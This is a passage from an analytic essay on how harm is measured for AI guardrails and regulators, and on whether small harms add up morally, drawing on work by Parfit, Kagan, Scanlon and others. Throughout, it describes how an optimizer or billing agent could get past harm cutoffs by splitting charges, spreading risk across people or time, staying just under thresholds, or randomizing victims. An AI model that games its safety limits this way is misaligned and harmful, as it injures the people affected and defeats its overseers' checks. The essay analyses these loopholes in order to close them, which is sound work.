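Bengio and colleagues also prove that if the guardrail uses enough hypotheses, then with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, its estimate will not be below the true risk at any step in the sequence. The chance of an underestimate therefore doesn't grow over time. Even with accurate estimates, though, the total risk allowed under the limit grows as more actions are taken. The table shows the probability of at least one harmful event if every action is exactly at the limit and the risks are independent.

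| Limit per action | 25 actions | 1,000 actions | 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 22% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |

To keep the total risk at 10 percent over 25 actions, a designer would have to limit each action to a risk of about 0.42 percent, or divide the total unevenly among the actions. For an agent that takes 100,000 actions, the limit per action would have to be about one in a million. Overman and Bayati's method covers whole sequences, but it limits only the average rate of bad outcomes, not their total.

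Limiting the total risk over an episode would solve the problem in the simulation, where nothing carries over from one episode to the next. It would help less with a system in regular use, because each new episode would allow the same risk again, just as each new epoch did for Turner's agent.

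## Spreading harm over many people

When a harm falls on many people, an assessor has to combine the individual harms into one figure. The simplest options are the sum of everyone's harm, the harm to the worst-off person, the number of people harmed and the average harm. These figures can rank the same plans in opposite orders, so an optimizer's choice of plan can depend on which figure its rule uses.

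The table compares three plans that each do 1,000 units of harm in a population of 100,000. "Worst-off" means the person who suffers the most harm.

| Figure | 200 units to each of 5 people | 1 unit to each of 1,000 people | 0.01 units to each of 100,000 people | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
| Worst-off person's harm | 200 | 1 | 0.01 | Spreading |
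| Number of people harmed | 5 | 1,000 | 100,000 | Concentrating |
| Average over the population | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Neither |

The sum is the same for all three plans, so it gives no sign that five people in the first plan may be ruined.

Measuring harm by how much the worst-off person suffers leaves out how many people suffer. An agent that does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people could do the same to another 99,000, and the measure would still be 1. If harm is measured by the number of people harmed, the amount each person suffers is left out, so an agent that has already taken $1 from a customer can empty her account without raising the count.

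The average over the population is the sum divided by 100,000, so it ranks these plans in the same order as the sum. But the average depends on which population is chosen. The same 1,000 units of harm average 0.00001 over a country of 100 million people, instead of 0.01. An average over the victims alone can fall when total harm increases. If five people suffer 200 units each, the average is 200. If the agent then does one unit of harm to each of 995 others, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,995, but the average drops to about 2.

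One compromise is to measure the average effect on the worst-affected share of the population, which Kallus (2022) discusses in *What's the Harm?* Banks calculate expected shortfall the same way, but over possible outcomes instead of people. In the table's population, the worst-affected 1 percent is 1,000 people. Their average harm is 1 unit under the first two plans and 0.01 under the third. An agent judged by this measure gains nothing by spreading harm within that 1 percent, but it still gains by spreading harm more widely.

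### Counting the people harmed

Kallus mainly studies a version of the head count called the "fraction negatively affected," the share of people who would have a good outcome under an old arrangement but a bad one under a new arrangement. Suppose half of a website's users click on a link under the old design, and half do so under the new one. The redesign may have changed no one's response, or half the users may have started clicking while the other half stopped. If users' responses to the two designs are independent, a quarter of all users stopped.

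Data can only put limits on this fraction, as with the two treatments in the example from Richens and colleagues. The fraction is at least as large as any fall in the success rate, and no larger than either the share of people who succeed under the old arrangement or the share who fail under the new one. For the website, the limits are 0 and 50 percent.

Knowing more about the users can narrow the range. Suppose half of them are young and half are older. The redesign raises the click rate among young users from 30 to 70 percent and lowers it among older users from 70 to 30 percent. The overall rate stays at 50 percent, but at least 40 percent of the older users, or 20 percent of all users, must have stopped clicking.

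Kallus applied this method to a French experiment on counseling for unemployed people. On average, participants were slightly more likely to find work within six months with public counselors than with private ones. But after accounting for participants' characteristics, Kallus found that switching from private to public counseling must leave some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) similarly warns that an education policy can raise average test scores while disadvantaging some groups.

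A policy for a whole population can rarely avoid harming anyone, as *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) points out, so one option is to limit the fraction harmed. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a method that recommends treating a person only if a statistical test gives strong enough evidence that treatment won't leave her worse off. If the data come from a randomized experiment, the method keeps a new person's chance of harm at or below a chosen limit, without assuming anything about how people respond to treatment. One application is an AI-powered intervention meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

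Like Overman and Bayati's guarantee, Jin and Egami's limit applies to the rate of harm, not the total. With a limit of 5 percent, a policy for 100 million people may harm 5 million. The rate is measured over everyone, including people who receive no treatment, so a policy that treated only 5 percent of people and harmed all of them would meet the limit. Jin and Egami's method is also designed to produce good average outcomes, which makes it less likely to choose such a policy, but an optimizer with other goals might choose it.

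### "First, do no harm"

A debate over the maxim "first, do no harm" concerns whether doctors should care about this fraction at all. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes two readings of the maxim. On the counterfactual reading, a treatment harms any patient who would have done better without it. On the interventionist reading, a treatment harms a patient if her expected outcome, given what her doctor can know about her, is worse with it than without it.

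Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl defend the counterfactual reading and think the maxim gives harm more weight than benefit. Beckers and colleagues express their position as a rule to treat a patient only if

P(benefit) > (1 + λ) × P(harm)

where λ is the harm aversion that Richens and colleagues use. At λ = 0, the rule recommends treatment whenever it raises the recovery rate. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that doctors should follow exactly that policy, because it produces the most recoveries and any rule that departs from it produces fewer.

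In one of their examples, 49 percent of patients recover with treatment and 21 percent recover without it. Treating everyone therefore gives 28 more recoveries per 100 patients than treating no one. These rates are consistent with a treatment that harms nobody and benefits 28 percent, but also with one that harms 21 percent and benefits 49 percent. If the treatment does harm 21 percent, a doctor with λ above about 1.33 would withhold it, and 28 fewer patients per 100 would recover.

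The decision can therefore depend on a number that no trial can measure. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which some outcomes are partly random even when every cause is known. If such a model has no hidden causes, the fraction harmed has an exact value, in this example 0.51 × 0.21, or about 11 percent. With hidden causes and no further assumptions about them, the possible range is as wide as before.

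Sarvet and Stensrud point out that doctors accept a new treatment as proper care when trials show it is no worse on average than the old one, even though some patients would have done better on the old one. They argue that if proper care satisfies the maxim, the maxim can't forbid every counterfactual harm. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that the two readings lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

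Dawid and Senn have the stronger argument when patients look alike in advance. Each patient would choose the treatment for herself, since it raises her chance of recovery from 21 to 49 percent. Their rule also accounts for any known feature that makes a patient likely to do worse. It harms only people whom nobody could have identified beforehand, unlike a policy that knowingly sacrifices a few.

In this debate a patient either recovers or doesn't, so every harm is the same size and the head count agrees with the sum. The two can disagree when outcomes vary in severity. In the tuberculosis example of Sawant and Stensrud, counting the patients who lose can rank three treatments in a circle. They avoid the circle by comparing expected utilities, but the result depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes, from death to a full cure without side effects, have utilities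 of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Much of the appeal of a head count is that it requires only a ranking of the outcomes.

### A penalty for concentrated harm

Beckers and colleagues sketch a measure that starts with the sum and adds a penalty if the harm falls too heavily on one group. In this "collective utility model," the modeler lists in advance the groups that a policy should not harm disproportionately. The total is

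sum of everyone's harm + α

if some listed group's average harm exceeds the population's average by more than β. Otherwise it is the sum alone. Each person's harm is the expected harm from their earlier definition, with the weighting function applied to the probabilities.

They suggest that the list could include every group of up to five people. Suppose a modeler uses that list for the population of 100,000, with β = 10 and α = 5,000.

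| | 200 units to each of 5 people | 1 unit to each of 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Highest average in any listed group | 200 | 1 |
| Average in the population | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Difference | 199.99 | 0.99 |
| Penalty | 5,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6,000** | **1,000** |

Any β from 0.99 to just below 199.99 would separate the two plans in this way. The limit of five people makes no difference, because the list includes groups of one, and no group's average harm exceeds the harm to its worst-off member. Listing every small group therefore amounts to checking how far the worst-off person's harm exceeds the average.

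The reason for the penalty is fairness. A rule that requires certain people to work during a pandemic may mainly affect one sex or ethnic group. A new freeway may mostly harm one neighborhood, whose residents may be middle-class and racially mixed and so not a group that fairness researchers usually consider. Beckers and colleagues also count as a group a single victim such as Billy, the healthy passerby whose organs could save five patients.

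But the penalty doesn't protect Billy very well. If letting the patients die counts as harming them, each patient is also a group of one who suffers far more than the average person. Both options then incur the penalty, and Beckers and colleagues say the comparison then goes back to the sum, which favors killing Billy. If letting the patients die doesn't count as harm, the sum already protects him. The penalty makes a difference only if the list includes Billy but not the patients, and someone would have to justify that choice.

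The penalty can also miss harm to a large group. Suppose all 1,000 people who suffer one unit belong to a minority of 10,000. The minority's average harm is 0.1, only 0.09 above the population's. The penalty catches this only if β is below 0.09. But with every small group on the list, a β that low would also penalize a policy that harmed 1,000 people chosen at random, since any one of them is 0.99 above the population average. The modeler could fix this by setting a separate β for each kind of group.

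As with any cutoff, an optimizer can avoid the penalty by staying just under β. If β is 10, an agent can do 10 units of harm to each of 100 people without a penalty, because the difference is only 9.99. It can also draw five victims at random from the whole population instead of naming them. Everyone's expected harm is then 0.01, and there is no penalty. Many people would consider this lottery fairer, but the five people drawn still suffer 200 units each.

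Beckers and colleagues note that a large enough α guarantees that a policy without disproportionate harm will rank above any policy with it. But a large α can also reward additional harm, because the penalty depends on the gap between a group and everyone else. Suppose five people suffer 11 units each, nobody else suffers, and α is 1,000,000. The total is 1,000,055. If the agent also harms each of the other 99,995 people by one unit, the population's average rises just enough to remove the penalty, and the total falls to 100,050.

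### Why people object to concentrated risk

Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, offer a psychological explanation of why people care how a risk is distributed. They imagine that one unit of harm must fall on someone in a group of 100. It could fall on Bob for certain, on Bob or Chloe by coin toss, on Bob, Chloe or David with a one-third chance each, or on any of the 100 people by lottery. The expected harm is always one unit, but people react differently to each arrangement. Singling out Bob seems cruel, partly because people respond more strongly to a victim they can identify, while the lottery makes everyone worry.

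Heidari and colleagues model these reactions with a weighting function w that makes small probabilities seem larger than they are and large ones seem smaller. If k people share r units of expected harm equally, the total perceived harm is

k × w(r/k)

The table gives the results for one unit of harm with w(p) = exp(−√(−ln p)), one of a family of functions proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec.

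| People at risk | Chance of harm for each | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 33% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1% | 11.70 |

The coin toss seems least harmful, and Heidari and colleagues prove that this is true for a range of such functions. They compare the coin toss to a machine that some U.S. states used for lethal injections. Two people threw switches at the same time, and a computer randomly chose which set of syringes to use and then erased the record, so neither operator could be sure of having killed the prisoner.

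When there is more harm to distribute, the group size that seems least bad is larger, but still limited. In another example, a company has toxic waste that will cause three deaths on average wherever it goes. The company could bury the waste beside a house where three people live, spread it over a larger community, or release it over a city of three million, giving each resident a 1 in a million chance of a fatal disease. Under the model, the middle option can look best because it has neither identifiable victims nor millions of people at risk.

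Heidari and colleagues don't recommend choosing policies this way, and they support their model with real policies that fit it, not experiments that test it. The prediction also depends on people exaggerating small risks. If people instead ignore a 1 in a million chance, as Beckers and colleagues think they do with familiar dangers such as driving, releasing the waste over the city would seem to do no harm. Public discomfort may therefore restrain a company that spreads a frightening new risk, but it gives little protection against a familiar one.

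### A harm split in three directions

An optimizer can split a harm over time, probability and persons all at once. Suppose a product exposes each of 100 million people to a 1 in 10 million risk of death every month for ten years. The expected number of deaths is

100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 120 months = 1,200

A regulator ignores any risk below one in a million per person per month. Each monthly risk is a tenth of that, so the regulator measures zero harm in each of the 120 months. Each person's total risk over the ten years is about 12 in a million, so if the regulator applied the same cutoff to that total, it would count all 1,200 deaths.

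| What the regulator compares with the cutoff | Risk per person | Expected deaths counted |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk in one month | 0.1 in a million | 0 |
| Each person's risk over ten years | about 12 in a million | about 1,200 |

A penalty for concentrated harm would make no difference, because all of these 100 million people bear the same risk. The average risk and the worst-off person's risk are both about 12 in a million, and neither would change if only 1,000 people used the product.

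Adding up each person's risk over time still leaves a way around the cutoff. If the manufacturer moved the product to 100 million new customers every nine months, no one's total would exceed 0.9 in a million. Over ten years, about 1.3 billion people would use the product and about 1,200 would die from it, but the regulator would again count none of the deaths. To catch this, the regulator would also have to add up the risk across people, which would show 10 expected deaths in the first month.

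## Whether small harms add up morally

A regulator who multiplies a tiny risk by 100 million people assumes that the result matters. Some philosophers deny this. They think that no number of trivial losses amounts to a serious one, or that a loss nobody can notice isn't a loss at all. If they are right, a cutoff on small harms has a moral justification as well as a practical one.

The argument against them is short:

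1. Each piece of a split harm harms someone.
2. Harms to different people can be added together.
3. So dividing a harm does not, by itself, make it less bad.

The words "by itself" allow for cases where spreading a loss reduces the harm it does. If utility is logarithmic, for example, the reduction is about 28 percent for the million $1 charges. The claim about adding matters only when the pieces fall on different people. When the billing agent instead splits its theft over time, each customer's small losses add up without comparing one person with another.

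### Beans, switches and dials

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a village where 100 people are eating lunch. A hundred bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's meal. The next week they return but have qualms about doing it again. Then they notice that each lunch consists of 100 baked beans, and that the pleasure of a single bean is too small to detect. Each bandit therefore eats one bean from each plate. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but in the version told in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), the bandits leave pleased, believing they have done no harm.

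Glover's answer was a "Principle of Divisibility" for harms that come in degrees. If it takes 100 acts like mine to make a detectable difference, I have caused a hundredth of that difference. Under this principle, a bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 plates does as much harm as one who takes a whole lunch. In *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014), Kai Spiekermann finds the argument for this principle weak because Glover mainly points out how unattractive it would be to reject it.

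Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, adapted the beans example to pain. In the "Bad Old Days," each of 1,000 torturers has one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. The torturer turns a switch 1,000 times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference to the victim, but by the end the pain is severe. Each of the "Harmless Torturers" instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 victims' machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

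In a third case, only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in about as much pain from natural causes as 500 turns would produce. This "Single Torturer" presses the button once, knowing that nobody will notice and that no colleague will add to the effect.

| Case | What one torturer does | What a victim notices of it | A similar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Old Days | 1,000 turns on one victim | Severe pain | One agent makes many small charges to the same customer |
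| Harmless Torturers | One turn on each of 1,000 victims, as 999 others do the same | Nothing | Many agents each take a little from everyone |
| Single Torturer | One turn on each of 1,000 victims | Nothing | One agent takes a little from everyone, once |

Hardly anyone would excuse the torturers of the Bad Old Days. Parfit was inclined to think that the Single Torturer also acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed.

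In Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer, a man harms himself in small steps. He wears a device that passes a current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000, and he can't tell neighboring settings apart. Each week he may try all the settings before returning to his current one and deciding whether to go up by one. Each step up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. Every step looks like a good bargain. At the top he has $10 million and is in such pain that, in the version told in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he would pay any amount to be rid of the device. White (2017) finds the same puzzle in deciding whether to eat a doughnut today.

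Quinn's solution was for the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there. He goes wrong by judging each step against the one before. The example involves only one person, so his mistake can't be about adding up harms to different people.

### Losses that nobody notices

Parfit's main argument about unnoticed effects concerns a benefit. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, suffering from thirst, and 1,000 altruists have a pint of water each. They pour their pints into a cart that will share the water equally, so each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once 100 altruists have contributed, nobody could notice one more thousandth. Now make two assumptions:

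- Pain can't become better or worse by an amount that the sufferer couldn't notice.
- If pain A is at least as bad as pain B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C.

It follows that a man's thirst is as bad after 101 pints as after 100, as bad after 102 as after 101, and so on up to 1,000, so drinking a whole pint would relieve him no more than drinking a tenth of one. That is absurd, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

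Parfit rejects the assumption about noticing. He thinks a pain is worse if the person minds it more, and that people can be slightly wrong about how much they mind something. Someone who rejects the other assumption must admit that 900 pints together relieve a man's thirst even though no single pint does. Unnoticeable effects would then still matter as parts of a set. Either way, an act can be wrong because of effects too small to notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts this conclusion but questions Parfit's arguments for it.

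Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that when pain increases in small steps, some of the steps must feel different. Suppose a torture machine has 1,000 switches, which are turned on one at a time, and someone asks the victim at each stage, "Are you in pain?" The victim says no when all the switches are off and yes when they are all on. If every stage felt like the one before, the answer would never change. So at least one switch makes a difference to how the victim feels, and anyone who flips a switch without knowing whether it is such a switch risks causing that difference.

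Kagan compares this to buying chicken. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time 25 have sold. A customer then has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one is one more chicken raised and killed. Strictly, whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total. If 67 customers buy a chicken, none of them makes a difference, because 66 sales would have led to the same two orders. But if 150 do, each makes a difference, because 149 would have led to one order fewer.

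The expected harm from a randomly chosen switch is the same whether many switches each do a little or a few do a lot. If the victim's pain rises in 20 equal jumps over the 1,000 switches, a randomly chosen switch has a 20 in 1,000 chance of causing a twentieth of the pain. Its expected harm is therefore a thousandth of the total, the same as if every switch added an equal share.

This calculation assumes that customers don't know how many others will buy a chicken. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew that exactly 66 others would buy one could buy the 67th without doing harm. An optimizer may well have such information and use it to stay just below the tipping point. Unlike an agent that stays below a cutoff, it would then actually avoid the harm.

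### The dispute over whether some step must hurt

The philosopher Julia Nefsky uses the name "Problem of Collective Harm" for the apparent failure of such reasoning about consequences in cases where it ought to have force. In a 2011 reply to Kagan, she argued that his proof fails. Spiekermann explains the difficulty with an imaginary report from a victim. At one setting, the victim says for the first time that it hurts, but also says, "This feels just like the last one." Both statements can be sincere, so the change in the report doesn't show that the two settings feel different when the victim compares them directly.

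Someone may be unable to tell any shade in a series from the next and still see that the first is green and the last is orange. Likewise, each setting can feel the same as the next even though the first and last feel different. Kagan anticipates this objection and replies that two neighboring settings might feel different only when the victim compares each of them with a third, such as zero. Spiekermann thinks that with this reply Kagan gives up the claim that unnoticeable steps are impossible.

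Elizabeth Kahn's *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (2023) restates Nefsky's position in terms of electric current and pain. Pain depends on the current, but perhaps only large changes in the current change the pain. If so, flipping one switch has no chance of making things worse, so its expected harm is zero. Nefsky also doubts arguments from expected value more generally. According to Richard Yetter Chappell's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she notes that stores and suppliers may have buffers that make one purchase much less likely to matter than the average suggests.

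Chappell thinks that these cases always involve either many small differences or a few large ones. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), he lists five errors that lead people to think otherwise:

- They round a tiny chance of a huge effect down to zero.
- They suppose that a system responds to large changes but not small ones, forgetting that enough small changes make a large one.
- They generalize from the first step in a series, which may be unlike the later ones.
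- They use a vague word, such as "red," for something that changes gradually and precisely.
- They conclude that because an outcome depends on luck, no particular contribution could have made the difference.

The billing rule involves the first of these errors, applied to losses instead of chances. But the list doesn't settle the argument about pain, because Spiekermann distinguishes vague words from limited perception. His point about neighboring settings concerns what a victim can feel, however precisely the victim describes it.

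Nefsky and Spiekermann make the stronger case on whether unnoticeable steps are possible. But this does little to justify ignoring small harms, because both sides agree that the victim ends up in agony. The dispute is also mainly about experiences such as pain, whereas a customer who loses $1 has a dollar less to spend whether or not she notices.

Parfit suggests why people find it natural to ignore trivial effects. In a small community, nobody can do great harm without seriously affecting someone, so it is reasonable to judge harm by looking for a person with a serious complaint. In a city, one extra car might delay each of 1,000 people by two seconds. Most people would dismiss a two-second delay, but the combined delay is more than half an hour, which may be much longer than the driver saves by not taking the bus.

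### Acts that are wrong as a set

Parfit also wanted an argument that would convince people who deny that harms can be imperceptible. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms no one. A Harmless Torturer acts wrongly because he knows that enough others are pressing their buttons too.

Parfit's detailed version of this principle applies only if the victims suffer most when everyone takes part. But if one press makes no difference, they suffer just as much when one torturer stays home, so this version doesn't apply. Parfit saw this objection and said a more complicated principle could answer it, but he didn't give one. He later withdrew the whole approach in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), because he now thought it was never necessary to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

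Spiekermann tries to keep the idea by looking for the smallest sets of acts that a victim could notice. Suppose the victim notices two extra presses but never one. Pressing is then wrong if it is uncertain whether the other press in a noticeable pair will happen, because pressing adds to the expected harm. If everything else is already fixed, pressing is permissible. Spiekermann accepts that the last torturer may press the button once 999 others have pressed theirs, just as someone may pour a pint of water into a flood whose size nothing else can change.

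This has an odd result for an agent that plans to make all 1,000 presses itself. The early presses are wrong because the later ones are still undecided, but the last press is permissible because the other 999 have already happened. Someone who assessed the whole plan in advance would not have to exempt the last press.

*What Is the Point of Helping?* notes that some philosophers accept that nobody acts wrongly in cases like these and regard the outcome as merely unfortunate. That view might be tolerable for thousands of drivers who have never met, but it can't excuse one agent that carries out every piece. Kahn defines her subject, "essentially aggregative harm," as the result of acts that people don't intentionally coordinate, so a planned series of $9.99 charges isn't an example. The agent making those charges is in the same position as a torturer in the Bad Old Days, and Parfit can explain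 why each of those torturers acts wrongly just by pointing to the total effect of what that torturer does.

### The transmitter room

Even if every piece harms someone, that does not settle whether harms to different people add up to something that can outweigh a serious harm to one person.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes an accident at a television station. Equipment has fallen on a worker named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has another hour to run, and his injuries won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

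Anyone who adds up harms will eventually disagree, because if each viewer's disappointment counts for anything, enough disappointed viewers would justify leaving Jones where he is. If 100 million viewers miss 15 minutes each, they lose a total of 25 million hours of entertainment, or more than 2,800 years.

Scanlon avoids this with contractualism, his theory of right and wrong. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, people compare individuals' complaints one at a time. Jones's complaint about an hour of agony is far stronger than any viewer's complaint about missing part of a match, and viewers can't combine theirs.

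This restriction is hard to defend in every case. Parfit (2017) considers a principle that would have doctors give one person 20 more years of life instead of giving a thousand other people five more years each. The thousand would together lose 5,000 years, and Parfit thinks they could reasonably reject the principle. But five years of life isn't trivial, so one can agree with him and still want to rescue Jones.

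Comparing complaints one at a time also seems to favor the billing agent's owner too much, because the owner gains $1,000,000 and no customer loses more than $1. Scanlon has a good answer, because his test applies to general principles. If anyone could take a dollar from anyone else whenever it was profitable, each person would lose much more than a dollar. The owner also has no claim to the customers' money.

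The same answer applies to repeated interruptions. If stations had to cut off so many matches that viewers hardly ever saw one, a viewer could object to losing football altogether, which is a stronger complaint than losing 15 minutes. Contractualists can therefore add up small harms to one person, so their theory doesn't excuse splitting harm over time. But when someone has a serious need, the theory doesn't add up small harms to different people to outweigh it. If $1 from each of a million people would pay for a child's lifesaving operation, the child's complaint is stronger than that of any one person who pays, and many people who accept taxation would agree.

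### One death, five million headaches

Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that people who refuse to add up small harms end up contradicting themselves. Beckers and colleagues summarize the argument with three events:

- **A.** One person dies prematurely.
- **B.** Five million people have moderate headaches.
- **C.** Five million people each take a one in a million risk of dying.

Most people think one death is worse than any number of headaches. But five million headaches seem worse than five million people each facing a one in a million risk of death, since most of us think it is not unreasonable for people with headaches to take that risk by driving to a store for medicine. Exposing five million people to that risk, in turn, seems worse than one death. If poison gas did this to a city, about five people would die. These three judgments form a cycle, which Norcross avoids by accepting that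 enough headaches are worse than a death.

Beckers and colleagues reply that C stands for two different events. People underrate the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate the frightening new risk of gas. With a suitable weighting function for each story, the drivers' risk counts for less than their headaches, the risk from the gas counts for more than one death, and the comparisons no longer form a circle.

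This is a plausible account of how people reach the three judgments, but it doesn't show that the judgments are right. In both stories, the expected number of deaths is five and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 percent. A better reason for treating the stories differently is that the drivers choose the risk and get something for it, while the people in the city do neither.

Beckers and colleagues also suggest that A seems worse than any number of headaches because it concentrates harm on one person, and their penalty α could reflect this. But a fixed penalty only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh a death. If a headache counts as 1, a death as 1,000,000 and α as 10,000,000, more than 11 million headaches are worse than a death. To ensure that no number of headaches outweighs a death, the modeler would have to increase α as the population grew.

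### Adding only the stronger claims

A compromise called limited aggregation allows some small harms to add up but not others. Alex Voorhoeve defended a version of it in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Everyone an agent could help has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without help. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The agent adds up the relevant claims on each side, ignores the rest and helps the side with the larger total.

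Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking what a person may refuse to give up for a stranger. Most people think someone may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death. But nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

Patrick Tomlin showed in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) that views which add up only sufficiently strong claims respond strangely when more people join the two sides. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. One side has a single claim of 100 and the other has two claims of 60, so the agent helps the pair. Then ten people with claims of 8 join each side. The claims added to the first side count, because 8 is more than a tenth of 60, but those added to the second side don't, because 8 is less than a tenth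 of 100. The totals are now 180 and 120, so the agent helps the first side instead, even though both sides gained the same claims.

| | Side with one claim of 100 | Side with two claims of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Total at first | 100 | 120 |
| Strongest opposing claim | 60 | 100 |
| Are claims of 8 relevant? | Yes (13% of 60) | No (8% of 100) |
| Total after ten claims of 8 join each side | 180 | 120 |

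The same ten claims joined both sides, but the agent now has to switch. One could instead measure every claim against the strongest claim on either side, but this also has an odd result, because a side can lose when a person in greater need joins it. Suppose that 20 claims of 8 compete with two claims of 60. The claims of 8 are relevant, and their side wins by 160 to 120. If someone with a claim of 100 joins their side, the claims of 8 become irrelevant, and the side loses by 120 to 100.

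Joe Horton's *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020) uses risk to argue against limited aggregation, which forbids letting even one person die to cure any number of headaches. The argument, in outline, starts with an agent who can either cure one person's headache or protect someone else from a one in a million risk of death. Curing the headache seems right. But if the agent makes the same choice five million times, for different people, five million headaches are cured and about five people die. Limited aggregation forbids that outcome, even though each choice seemed right. Horton concludes that we should always add harms up. A defender of limited aggregation could insist on judging the choices together, but would then need a rule for which choices belong together. Anyone who splits a harm into small pieces also relies on there being no such rule.

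Any sharp line between harms that can add up and harms that can't faces a related difficulty. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, imagines a government that regards some number of intensive care patients as a catastrophe that no economic gain could justify. Its experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most one patient fewer than that number, so a large enough gain can justify avoiding a lockdown. Then an unreliable expert predicts one more patient. Because this expert might be right, no gain is now enough. If the government makes the line vague to avoid this, its preferences may go in a circle or leave it with no permissible option. Stefánsson allows that a sharp line may make sense for a harm that either happens or doesn't, such as human extinction.

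An optimizer can also exploit the cutoff by spreading harm over more people. Suppose the strongest opposing claim is 100 and claims below a tenth of that are again ignored. Harming 50 people by 12 units each counts as 600, but harming 100 people by 6 units each counts as zero, even though the total harm is the same. Splitting the harm over time wouldn't get around the cutoff, provided that each person's claim covers everything the plan does to that person.

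### Judging a risk before or after it falls on someone

Contractualists disagree about how to compare complaints when nobody knows who will be harmed. In Johann Frick's example from *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine, and there is time to produce only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.

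If we judge the vaccines by how people fare in the end (the "ex post" view), the first is better, because about 1,000 children will die with the second, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a limp. If we judge them by each person's prospects beforehand (the "ex ante" view), the second is better, because every parent thinking only of their own child would probably choose it. Frick defends the ex ante view. He would judge differently if doctors already knew which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to protect, since those children would have a strong complaint.

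Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued against such reasoning in 2013. Suppose we would choose the first vaccine if we had a list of the children who would die with the second. We already know that some children would die with the second, and that we would choose the first whatever names were on the list. It then seems strange to choose the second just because we haven't seen the names. A defender of the ex ante view can answer that we owe a justification to each actual child, and that none of them can now complain of anything worse than a 0.1 percent risk.

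That answer is convincing when everyone at risk also benefits, as the children do, but less so when they don't. Suppose five million people each face a one in a million risk of death from poison gas, while one other person will certainly die. On the ex ante view, each of the five million has a weak complaint and the one person has a very strong one. If we compare these complaints one at a time, we should prevent the single death and allow the gas to kill about five people.

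The verdict on the billing agent's lottery can depend on whether it is judged before or after the draw. On the ex post view, the lottery is like the undisguised theft, because some customers end up losing $25,000. On the ex ante view, what matters is each customer's small chance of being drawn, so the lottery seems to be like the $1 charges. But Frick adds a further test. If a policy has several steps, the agent must be able to justify each step to everyone affected at the time of taking it. He uses this to rule out choosing people by lot for deadly medical experiments, since whoever carried out the policy would eventually have to harm a particular person. The billing agent fails the same test when it charges the customers it has drawn.

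The test doesn't catch a plan that leaves the last step to chance. For example, a manufacturer that sells a product with a one-in-ten-million risk of death each month does nothing more, after the sale, to the customers who die. An optimizer judged by the ex ante view would therefore do better to release a hazard than to hold a lottery.

### What the views imply for cutoffs and splitting

The table shows what each view implies about a fixed cutoff, like the billing agent's $10, and about someone who splits a harm to stay below it.

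| View | Is a fixed cutoff defensible? | Is it wrong to split a harm on purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to different people add up (Parfit, Kagan, Norcross) | Only as a shortcut when little is at stake | Yes, unless spreading the harm reduces it enough to justify the act |
| Only noticeable changes in experience are harms | For pain, yes; for money or risks of death, no | Yes, if any victim notices the total |
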